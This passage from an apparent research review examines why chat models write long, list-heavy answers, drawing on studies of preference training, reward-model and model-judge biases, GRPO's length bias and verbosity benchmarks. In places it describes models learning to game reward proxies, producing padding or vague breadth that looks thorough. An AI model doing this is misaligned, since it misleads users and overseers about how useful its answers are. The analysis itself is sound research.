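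To test desirability, the researchers asked GPT-4 for biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. The judge preferred ordinary answers to all of these, and to answers full of broad, unrelated details. Desirability and information mass evidently both influence the judge, although the experiments do not establish that their effects simply add up.

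GPT-4 was the judge in those experiments, but Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people from the technology industry with expertise in language models. These raters compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with versions written under instructions to be concise or detailed. They chose the concise version 11% of the time and the detailed version 62%. This is strong evidence that people value information, at least when they are asked, as these raters were, which answer addresses the query more accurately.

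Cutting down the ordinary answer lowered its win rate by 39 points, while expanding it raised the rate by only 12. About half of that gain was due to length, since raters chose the detailed version 56% of the time when the other answers were of similar length.

GPT-4's judgements of its own answers show the length beyond which longer answers stop being better. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers within set word limits, then judge them against its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

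| Word limit | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 21% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 63% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67% |

In the longest group, information mass kept rising but the win rate fell, which the researchers attribute to a loss of desirability. Extra length may well make an answer less desirable to people sooner than it does to GPT-4. In one case, where the question asked only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a redundant answer of several hundred words, while the human raters chose the shorter one.

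The strongest evidence in favour of preference training is a comparison of three Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. Training made their answers 39% to 45% longer and raised their win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Against answers matched for length, the gains were still 3.2 to 7.0 points. Since most of the improvement remained, the models had learned something the judge valued besides writing more. The judge was again GPT-4, and the experiment does not show whether it valued better instructions.

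How much information is useful also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) distinguish length-sensitive questions from length-neutral ones. They expect people to want a fuller answer when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, which is length-sensitive. A direct reply is enough for a length-neutral question, such as what makes garlic spicy. A reward model that ignored length would judge answers to length-sensitive questions badly, and always rewarding length would cause the same problem for length-neutral ones.

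Bu and colleagues tested this on the WebGPT comparisons. An ordinary reward model predicted people's choices 62.2% of the time. Balancing the training pairs by length lowered its accuracy to 59.1%, and removing length from the score lowered it to 57.9%. Their own reward model, which scores length and quality separately and then weights length according to the question, reached 63.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that removing length altogether discards part of a real preference.

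The experiment is weaker evidence about which questions call for long answers. Although Bu and colleagues describe the two kinds in terms of the question, they sorted the test data by the outcome. A pair counted as length-sensitive if people chose the longer answer and length-neutral if they chose the shorter one, so any reward model that scores longer answers higher will do well on the first group and badly on the second. A question about garlic would count as length-sensitive if people chose the longer reply because it was correct. Their comparison of Reddit forums is better evidence because the forum is fixed before anyone votes. The correlation between length and readers' ratings differed across forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Neither analysis measures procedural steps, though a request for a recipe would presumably need more of them than a question about an ingredient.

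### Choosing an answer and using it

Choices between two finished answers may not reveal what people want from a chatbot every day. A long answer is little trouble for annotators, who read it once and rarely carry out the steps, and comparing it with a shorter one shows them what the shorter one left out. A person using a chatbot normally sees a single answer, has to find the useful part, and can ask for more if it is too brief. Paired comparisons might therefore overstate the demand for completeness. They could also understate it, since someone halfway through descaling a kettle may be glad of an instruction that looked unnecessary on first reading.

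The best evidence from people's own tasks is in *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. 23,707 people in Britain and the United States discussed whatever mattered to them with two anonymous models and then compared the two, producing 50,769 votes with a clear winner. A language model scored the conversations for various features. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, Prolific found that one standard deviation more verbosity multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96. The figure was 1.28 for doing more to achieve the person's goal and 1.21 for fitting the answer to the person's situation. These results support the view that people want answers they can use, but not the view that they want longer ones.

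It is also hard to reconcile with *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which length carried more weight than any other measured feature. The verbosity score may explain some of the conflict. Prolific treats it as a measure of length, yet its correlation with goal achievement is only −0.02. Longer answers usually contain more information, so a plain word count would probably have shown a stronger relationship. The language model may instead have scored how excessive an answer seemed.

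Participants' comments suggest that they wanted substance but resented how long the answers were. They praised some models for being thorough but complained about "walls of text" from the same models. Others found concise models "too stingy" when they wanted depth. Completeness alone was not enough to make people prefer a model, since reasoning models had top scores for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking.

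Presentation may matter less in longer conversations. On Compar:IA, the association between bold text and winning was substantially smaller when people had exchanged several messages before voting. However, users chose whether to continue, and those who did may differ from those who voted after one answer.

HUMAINE also asked people to rate, from one to five, how likely they would be to use the winning model again, which is a closer measure of satisfaction than a vote. The average was 4.52 when the winner was better on every aspect or tied on just one, 4.40 when it tied on more, and 4.27 when it was worse on at least one. However, Prolific reports these ratings by type of judgement rather than by length of answer, and people gave them straight after the comparison. A trial would be much better evidence of what people want if it assigned them to shorter or longer answers for several weeks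 and recorded whether they finished their tasks, asked follow-up questions and came back.

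## The view that other parts of training and deployment supply the detail

The third explanation is that much of the detail would be there without preference training. Reward-model errors and people's liking for fuller answers can shape a chat model only through that training. But a model could also pick up the habit from the example answers it imitates, from training on problems that a program can check, from a tendency to say more when unsure, or from the instructions and settings a company adds afterwards. The evidence is much stronger for example answers than for the other sources. As elsewhere, most of the evidence is about length, some is about lists, and hardly any is about procedural steps.

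### Example answers

It takes few example answers to teach a model a format such as the numbered list.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 200 of the answers from wikiHow, using each article's title as the prompt ("How to cook an omelette?"). These articles average 1,811 tokens, more than three times the average for any other source, so a fifth of the examples supplied about 53% of the answer text. Another 400 answers came from Stack Exchange. The researchers dropped any shorter than 1,200 characters and removed links and images, but kept the lists. The training set therefore contained many long and often instructional answers.

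People rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and later training only teaches it which format to use with people. On this view, a few examples could teach a model to use numbered lists.

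*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest figures on length. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 longest of the 52,000 example answers in Alpaca. The table compares the result with other models built on Llama-2-7B. Lengths are in characters, from the AlpacaEval 2.0 test.

| Training | Example answers | Preference data | Average length |
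|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all answers | 52,000 | none | 586 |
| LIMA's examples | 1,000 | none | 1,360 |
| Alpaca, longest answers | 1,000 | none | 1,810 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 27,000 | 3 million | 1,479 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO | 326,000 | 64,000 | 1,663 |

Choosing different examples from the same set tripled the length of the model's answers and took it past both preference-trained models. Some of that length must have come from answers that ran on until the cutoff, because when Zhao and colleagues raised the limit on an answer from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average length rose from 1,810 to 2,290 but the win rate did not improve. Length also depends on the base model, since Mistral-7B trained on the same 1,000 answers averaged only 937.

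Some of the extra text was useful, though. In 425 comparisons, human evaluators who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. Language-model judges also preferred it, even when the researchers forced the other model to write at least 150 tokens.

Unlike the other two experiments, *Balancing the Budget* (2025) follows one model, Llama 3 8B, through both stages of training, using grade-school maths problems. The untuned model's answers averaged 289 characters. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples they averaged 426, close to the 457 of the training answers. Preference training on a further 9,000 examples raised the average only to 446, so the supervised stage accounts for nearly 90% of the growth. But when the researchers skipped that stage and applied preference training directly to the untuned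 model, answers reached 568 characters and often rambled. Preference training could evidently add length here, but it added little once the example answers had fixed the format. The test covered only 50 problems, and a maths solution leaves less room for extra advice than an answer to a question about a kettle does.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the untuned model would have ranked each token of the answers, given everything before it. On average, the untuned model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, including ones that open lists, such as "Here", "including" and "1". The two models also differed most near the start of an answer.

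These percentages understate the importance of tuning. Once the tuned model has written "1.", the untuned model will usually continue the list, so one changed token near the start can determine the form of everything that follows. But the finding does show that the untuned model can already write the list, and that preference training isn't needed to make it start one. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning, departed from their base models at much the same tokens as Llama-2-Chat, which also had RLHF.

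Later work has challenged the superficial alignment hypothesis, mainly over ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems. The second was much better at maths, yet GPT-4o preferred the first model's answers to maths questions, even though many of those answers were wrong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may not be as superficial as earlier findings suggested. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) says that people on both sides had used the hypothesis to mean different things, and redefines it by the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. None of these papers disputes that examples teach format. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*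 (2026) criticises standard fine-tuning because it can teach a model to copy a dataset's wordiness without improving its reasoning. On one set of reasoning problems, standard fine-tuning gave the longest answers and substantially lower accuracy than the alternatives.

Example answers can't fully explain the detail either. The Tülu 3 model in Lambert's illustration switched from prose to numbered points only at the DPO stage, even though its developers used a version of DPO that controls for length. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that preference-tuned models wrote substantially longer answers.

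### Rewards for checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, such as maths and coding tasks, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on human preferences. Outputs often get longer during this training, partly because more working can help a model reach the right answer and partly because of a quirk in the GRPO algorithm.

GRPO gives each answer $y_i$ in the group sampled for a problem an advantage, which is positive if its reward $r_i$ is above the group's average:

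$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Leaving out a clipping step that limits the size of each update, training then maximises the group's average of

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Dividing by $|y_i|$ gives each token less weight in a longer answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer carries a penalty of 0.01, and each token of the long one 0.001. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. It also encourages short right answers more strongly than long ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a model that is mostly right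 should drift towards shorter answers and a model that is mostly wrong towards longer ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that this bias contributed to the steady growth in the length of outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which distorts how much weight problems of different difficulty receive. Another variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token counts the same whether its answer is long or short. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both as partial fixes.

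The bias seems to be real but small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on right and wrong answers gave longer outputs than training on right answers alone, as the formula predicts. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left right answers to grade-school maths problems at 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones by 5%, from 281 to 295, but this was measured on only 100 problems and early in training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect in GRPO as "not very significant", because right and wrong answers roughly balance, though it reports a larger effect in the related algorithm GSPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers from a small Qwen model were longer than right ones under GRPO. This is weaker evidence, since a hard problem can lead to both more working and more mistakes.

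The same fault may affect preference training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them divided by answer length, contrary to the algorithm's definition. Some of the growth in answer length under RLHF might therefore come from the code, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, since answers did not grow when Singhal and colleagues rewarded harmlessness.

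All these experiments count the whole output, including the working. Commercial reasoning models usually put their working in a separate trace, which the product hides or collapses, and then write a reply for the user. A program that checks only the final result does not directly reward a longer reply. In maths the working is a series of steps, so a user who can see it gets a kind of procedural detail. However, no simple program can check instructions for descaling a kettle, so this training could make them more detailed only if a habit learned on maths or code spread to other questions. None of these studies tests whether that happens.

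### Uncertainty

A model may also write more when it is unsure of the answer, adding qualifications and alternatives instead of stating a fact. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, measured how often models used more words than necessary despite being told to be concise. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found this behaviour in every model and dataset they examined, and that GPT-4 showed it about half the time on some tasks. Wordy answers were often less accurate, and wordiness increased with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.

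This correlation doesn't show that uncertainty causes the extra words. A difficult question may simply need a longer answer and also be easier to get wrong. Preference training could also be involved, if judges prefer a hedged answer to a bare guess. And uncertainty does little to explain long answers to easy questions. When Borisov and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 who discovered penicillin, it named Alexander Fleming, then described the contaminated dish, the later work at Oxford, wartime production and the 1945 Nobel Prize. The model was very unlikely to be unsure about Fleming, and it added history rather than hedging. The additions also contained no step-by-step instructions.

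### Prompts and product settings

A company can change how much a model writes without training it further. It can put a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before every conversation, or offer a setting that makes answers shorter or longer.

Lin and colleagues got longer answers from the untuned Llama-2-7B by changing its prompt, without changing its weights. When they gave the model some plain examples of questions and answers, its own answers averaged 87 words. They then replaced these with three restyled examples and a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and polite assistant. Each restyled answer restated the question, gave numbered points with a topic and details where suitable, and closed with a summary. The model's answers now averaged 200 words, compared with 247 for Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4's rating of their helpfulness rose from 3.3 to 4.2 out of 5. Because the examples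 and the system prompt changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much a system prompt does alone.

Models that have already been tuned may be harder to steer toward shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues told their Mistral model to "answer in as few words as possible", and its answers shrank only from 184 tokens to 158. None of the wordings they tried worked on Llama-2-7B. These are small models from 2023, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better. Where a length setting works well, the model presumably learned to respond to it during training, so product choices and training are not entirely separate causes.

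System prompts also make it harder to apply research results to everyday use. Researchers commonly query commercial models through an API, without the instructions that the company adds in its own app. Those instructions may be part of the reason people see long answers in the app.

### How much chat models differ

If preference training inevitably produced excess detail, every preference-trained chat model should show it. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a short answer. Sixty of the prompts are empty or too vague to act on, such as "help" or "42", 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its response exceeds the length of that answer,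 not counting formatting symbols or any separate reasoning trace. The researchers took each model's median score for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians into an index.

| Model | Index | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
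| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude spread, and the first and last models differ by a factor of more than sixty. The middle half of the ranking spans only about 150 to 350 characters. The table covers models only up to late 2025.

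Preference training does not inevitably produce excess detail. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and it adds about 50 characters. Greater ability does not automatically bring extra length either, since the most concise model dates from 2023. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). A developer can also reduce excess length quickly. GLM 4.5 scored 1,427 and GLM 4.6 scored 931, but GLM 4.7 scored 66.

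Borisov and colleagues also ran several models on YapBench with reasoning switched on and off, counting only the visible reply. Switching reasoning on added two or three characters to the index for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It halved the index for DeepSeek V3.2, from 426 to 215, and tripled it for Qwen-Plus, from 267 to 800. Hidden reasoning therefore does not reliably make the visible answer longer. Because the test compares two modes of the same model, it does not isolate the effect of training on checkable answers.

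The spread can't show which stage of training caused it. The 76 models differ in pretraining, example answers, preference data and much else, and Borisov and colleagues did not test any of them before and after a single stage. Differences between reward models could explain much of the variation, as they did for the use of lists in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

Default instructions might also account for some of the detail. The researchers sent no system prompt, but when they typed "1" to Olmo 3.1 32B Think, the model referred in its reasoning trace to a system prompt with a sample greeting, then replied with that greeting. Either the service had added a default prompt or the model had made one up.

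YapBench also leaves out the requests most relevant to step-by-step detail. A question about descaling a kettle would not qualify, because a good answer needs several instructions. The extra text that YapBench counts is mostly explanation. For example, when asked for the Git command that shows the status of a project's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, then added a list of what it shows, a sample output and several variations. A model could score very well on YapBench and still not say how long to leave the descaler in the kettle. Borisov and colleagues plan to add a control set of tasks for which detail is useful, including step-by-step instructions.

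### Who wrote the example answers

Even where example answers supply the detail, preference training may be its original source, because the examples often come from models that have already had such training. The Alpaca answers came from text-davinci-003, which Zhou and colleagues call DaVinci003 and describe as trained with RLHF. Zhao and colleagues used no preference data when they fine-tuned a model on the longest of these answers, but they trained it to imitate a model whose developers had used such data. In a later version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the examples, with a prompt that suggested adjusting the level of detail and adding bullet points. Vicuna, one of the models that learned list openers from supervised fine-tuning alone, was an attempt to replicate ChatGPT.

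Lin and colleagues likewise put numbered lists in the examples in their restyled prompts because ChatGPT and similar models use them so often. They presume that ChatGPT learned this style from a reward model trained on human feedback. If they are right, three examples in a prompt transferred the style from a preference-trained model to an untuned one.

LIMA is the main exception. People wrote its wikiHow articles and forum answers, and the researchers wrote another 200 answers. Yet Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on this material wrote answers only 8% shorter than those of Llama-2-Chat, which was trained on 3 million preference comparisons. Part of that length may be repetition, which Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw in models trained on LIMA. Human preferences still had some influence, because Zhou and colleagues took only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if readers' votes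 gave it a score of at least 10.

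## Whether reward models value detail more than people do

If a reward model values detail more than people do, the chat model trained with it learns to write more than people would choose. In the most direct comparison of reward models with people, the reward models overvalued length, valued lists about as much as people did, and often scored a broad, vague answer above a specific one. The experiments on step-by-step solutions did not compare reward models with people, and their results are mixed.

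### Answers rewritten twice

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models with human judges on five features of an answer: length, structure (mainly lists), technical jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. To separate length from information, and each feature from the others, the researchers made counterfactual pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature.

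GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, following an instruction such as "make the answer longer but change nothing else." It then rewrote the longer version to make it short again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer. Rewriting tends to alter other things too, such as tone and word choice, but these side effects should largely cancel out when both answers are rewrites.

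Each feature had 100 pairs of answers. For length, structure and jargon, the questions were single sentences that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. Three paid participants from Britain or the United States judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs instead.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often the reward models chose the answer with more of the feature, and how often that choice conflicted with the human majority. The second measure is needed because a reward model could choose the longer answer as often as people do, but on different questions. Across the five features, the reward models conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. Not all of these conflicts are reward model errors, since the reported agreement rates imply that about 22% of individual human votes also departed from the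 majority.

The researchers then calculated how strongly the difference in each feature correlated with the choice between the two answers. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. People leaned slightly against the features that raised the reward, so the paper understates the contrast when it describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences. However, these averages combine flattery and jargon with length and lists, so they don't measure a preference for detail.

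### Length and lists

The separate figures are more informative.

| Answer with more of the feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More structured | 89.5% | about the same |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models valued length more than people did. People chose the longer answer in about 30 of the 89 pairs that produced a majority, whereas the reward models usually scored it higher. People's preference was weak on individual pairs, since the agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about one pair in six. But 30 out of 89 is well below the half expected by chance, so people leaned towards shorter answers overall.

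It is less clear what the longer answers added. In the paper's example, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one mentions jogging, resistance training and at least 30 minutes a day, but in ponderous prose about "muscular fortification". It gives readers more to act on, even though the instruction was to change only the length. If many pairs were like this, some people may have rejected the writing style rather than the detail, so we can't infer from the result how people would judge extra instructions in plain language.

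With lists, the reward models matched people's overall rate, but they were not good at recognizing when a list was unsuitable. Two judges who each chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, with no regard to the question, would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 12.6% (the paper elsewhere gives about 15%), which is only somewhat better. They had learned that people usually like lists, but not much about the exceptions. A chat model optimized against them would probably use lists for the exceptions as well. (The paper's appendix prints the wrong instruction for turning structured answers back into plain ones, a request to remove flattery, so it is unclear exactly how GPT-4o produced the plain versions.)

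The reward models' training data contained a weaker preference for lists. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other answer had no such structure. People's own preference was also much stronger on the rewritten pairs than in the training data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs. Comparing the reward models' 89.5% only with the 65.5% in their training data would wrongly suggest that they exaggerated people's preference.

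### Broad answers and specific ones

The test of vagueness is more relevant to procedural detail. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to mention more topics without explaining any of them, then rewrote that version to go deeper into the most relevant topic at roughly the same length. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

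One of the questions is about natural language processing research on generating clarifying questions. The specific answer describes the move to models such as BERT and how developers train them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague one makes a general remark under each of eight labels, including "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". The human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward model preferred the vague one.

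A reward like this could make answers look thorough while leaving out what the reader needs. Asked about the kettle, a model might learn to comment briefly on choosing a descaler, protecting the heating element and preventing future build-up, but not to say how long to wait. The slow-cooker recipe in *How2Everything* has the same fault, since it gives eight steps but no cooking times. If reward models often favour breadth over specifics, the first explanation needs qualifying, because the reward may be producing the appearance of detail more than procedural detail itself.

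However, the evidence for this is limited. The human judges were the researchers, who knew what they were testing, although their judgements were the most consistent of the five sets. All the questions were research questions in their own field rather than requests for instructions. In the printed example, only the vague answer has labelled points, so the reward model may have been responding to format.

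### How little biased data it takes

A reward model can learn to strongly prefer a format from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, the researchers removed every pair containing a list from their preference data, then trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on answers that differed only in whether they had a list, and it chose the list 51% of the time, so it had almost no preference. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. They repeated the experiment with bold text.

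| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why so few were enough. When two answers are identical except for a list, the reward model can fit the judge's choice only by changing the value it gives the list. Such clean pairs are presumably rare in real preference data, and the filtered dataset had no examples of a list losing. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to a few such pairs, but it doesn't show how existing models acquired their preferences.

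The researchers next used these reward models to train chat models. Every model trained with DPO used more lists and bold text than the model it started from, even when the reward model was almost neutral on lists. Removing lists from the reward model's data therefore did not stop the chat models from using more of them, perhaps because lists came with other content that scored well. The effect was larger with online methods, in which the chat model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round of online training on 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

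Existing reward models vary widely in how often they choose the list. ArmoRM chose it 50.5% of the time, FsfairX 68.5%, and a model that compares answers in pairs 93.5%. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, but not those involving format, and the retrained version chose the list 84% of the time.

*From Lists to Emojis* treats any preference rate other than 50% as bias because the two answers have the same content. That standard is doubtful if people find lists easier to use. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the structured version about nine times in ten. Compared with that rate, ArmoRM undervalues lists, and the model with the strongest preference for them is close to human taste.

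### Step-by-step solutions

Researchers can directly vary the steps in a maths solution, although those steps explain how to reach a number rather than tell readers what to do.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, tested whether chat models work through unnecessary steps. They took grade-school maths problems and replaced the final question with one whose answer was already in the text. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas and two small ones, a large pizza has 16 slices, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. Llama-2-70B added up the slices in all four pizzas and replied that Albert could eat 48.

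The researchers counted an answer as redundant if it contained a calculation. The three Llama-2 chat models calculated in 80% to 89% of their answers, Claude 2 in 75%, ChatGPT in 47% and GPT-4 in 12%. ChatGPT was right 97% of the time when it did not calculate and 61% when it did. The researchers estimated that about 15% of the 2,978 questions were invalid, which may account for some of the errors.

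Chiang and Lee wanted to find out whether reward models were responsible, but they didn't have access to the ones used for ChatGPT and Llama, so they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers instead. Each pair contained a long solution with needless calculations and a short sentence giving the correct number. When the long answer was also correct, both judges favoured it. When it was wrong, ChatGPT still consistently favoured it, while GPT-4 chose the short, correct answer 61% of the time and the long, wrong one 34% of the time.

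This is weak evidence about reward models. A chat model's judgements may differ from those of the reward model used to train it. Chiang and Lee found the long answers hard to use themselves, but they did not collect human judgements. The alternative to a long answer was also unusually short, just a bare sentence, and people might have preferred something in between.

Chiang and Lee also suggest that supervised examples may have taught the models to reason step by step about anything that looks like a maths problem. Much of this behaviour was a default that an instruction could override. When Chiang and Lee added one sentence telling the models to omit the steps if a question was simple enough, Llama-2-7B's rate of needless calculation fell from 89% to 33% and its accuracy rose from 41% to 68%.

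The chat models and judges in that study date from 2023. *One Bias After Another* tested newer reward models on solutions to similar maths problems. For each problem, the researchers collected a wrong solution and a correct one, both typically under 200 words. They then had a small Llama model rewrite the correct solution to be two to three times longer, with an instruction to "detail each step thoroughly". The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

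| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution explains every step |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model has the expected bias. It did not reliably choose the correct solution when both were of similar length, but it usually did when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct solution explained every step. Since the wrong solution was the same in both comparisons, the AllenAI model must have scored at least a quarter of the expanded solutions below the shorter versions they came from. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference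 for long answers. The small Llama model may also have introduced errors when it expanded the solutions, which would justify lower scores.

For these maths problems, current reward models don't push chat models towards fuller explanations, and if anything push them towards briefer ones. No people judged the solutions, so this doesn't show that reward models value explanation less than people do. Someone learning to solve such problems might well want the longer version.

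The same paper also reports positive correlations between reward and length on a broad set of prompts. These don't necessarily contradict the result, because they pool answers to different questions, some of which need more text. When the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only about 0.10 in size on general requests and 0.08 on maths problems, averaged over the five reward models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, also among answers to the same prompt.

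The bias towards length has evidently weakened, but even a weak bias may lengthen answers. In 2026, Li and colleagues saw their models' answers double in length when trained with a learned reward.

Reward models are also unlikely to be why chat models add qualifications when unsure. In *One Bias After Another*, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered the rate at which reward models chose them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6 points.

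Needless steps in reasoning models may have little to do with preferences. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) estimates that more than 60% of the steps four such models wrote when solving two sets of maths problems were redundant. It attributes this to rewards that depend only on the final answer and so do not discourage extra steps.

### Differences among model judges

If the language models that stand in for human judges value detail more than people do, they can mislead both developers and researchers.

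*From Lists to Emojis* reports that GPT-4 usually preferred length, lists and bold text more strongly than people did. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the answers that people preferred were on average 20% longer than the ones they rejected. In GPT-4's judgements on AlpacaEval, the difference was 36%. In another dataset, where GPT-4 had to score helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately, it was only 13%. The three datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the preference for longer answers depends on the judge's instructions as well as on who is judging.

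Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models judge the same pairs of answers. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then tried to expand it without adding facts, which gave 50 pairs. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The table also gives the scores when the judge had to analyse the answers step by step before deciding.

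| Judge | Simple instructions | Step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

The gap between Llama and Claude is too large to be chance. Claude's score is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, so it is better evidence that Claude doesn't prefer longer answers than that it prefers shorter ones. GPT-4o looks unbiased with simple instructions but not when it must analyse the answers first. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's attempt at a longer answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not always the padded one. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer versions of these models may behave differently.

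When Soumik cut long, complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore seem to reward useful text and filler alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested commercial models as judges, and found that the models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

In Soumik's tests, formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. On 30 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o 53%, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. This conflicts with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people choose structured answers about as often as reward models do. Their finding has better support, since Soumik was one of the two annotators and the two agreed on only about half the pairs.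 The kind of question may explain some of the difference, because the judges' preference for Markdown was generally strongest on maths, coding and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, and people's preference may vary in the same way.

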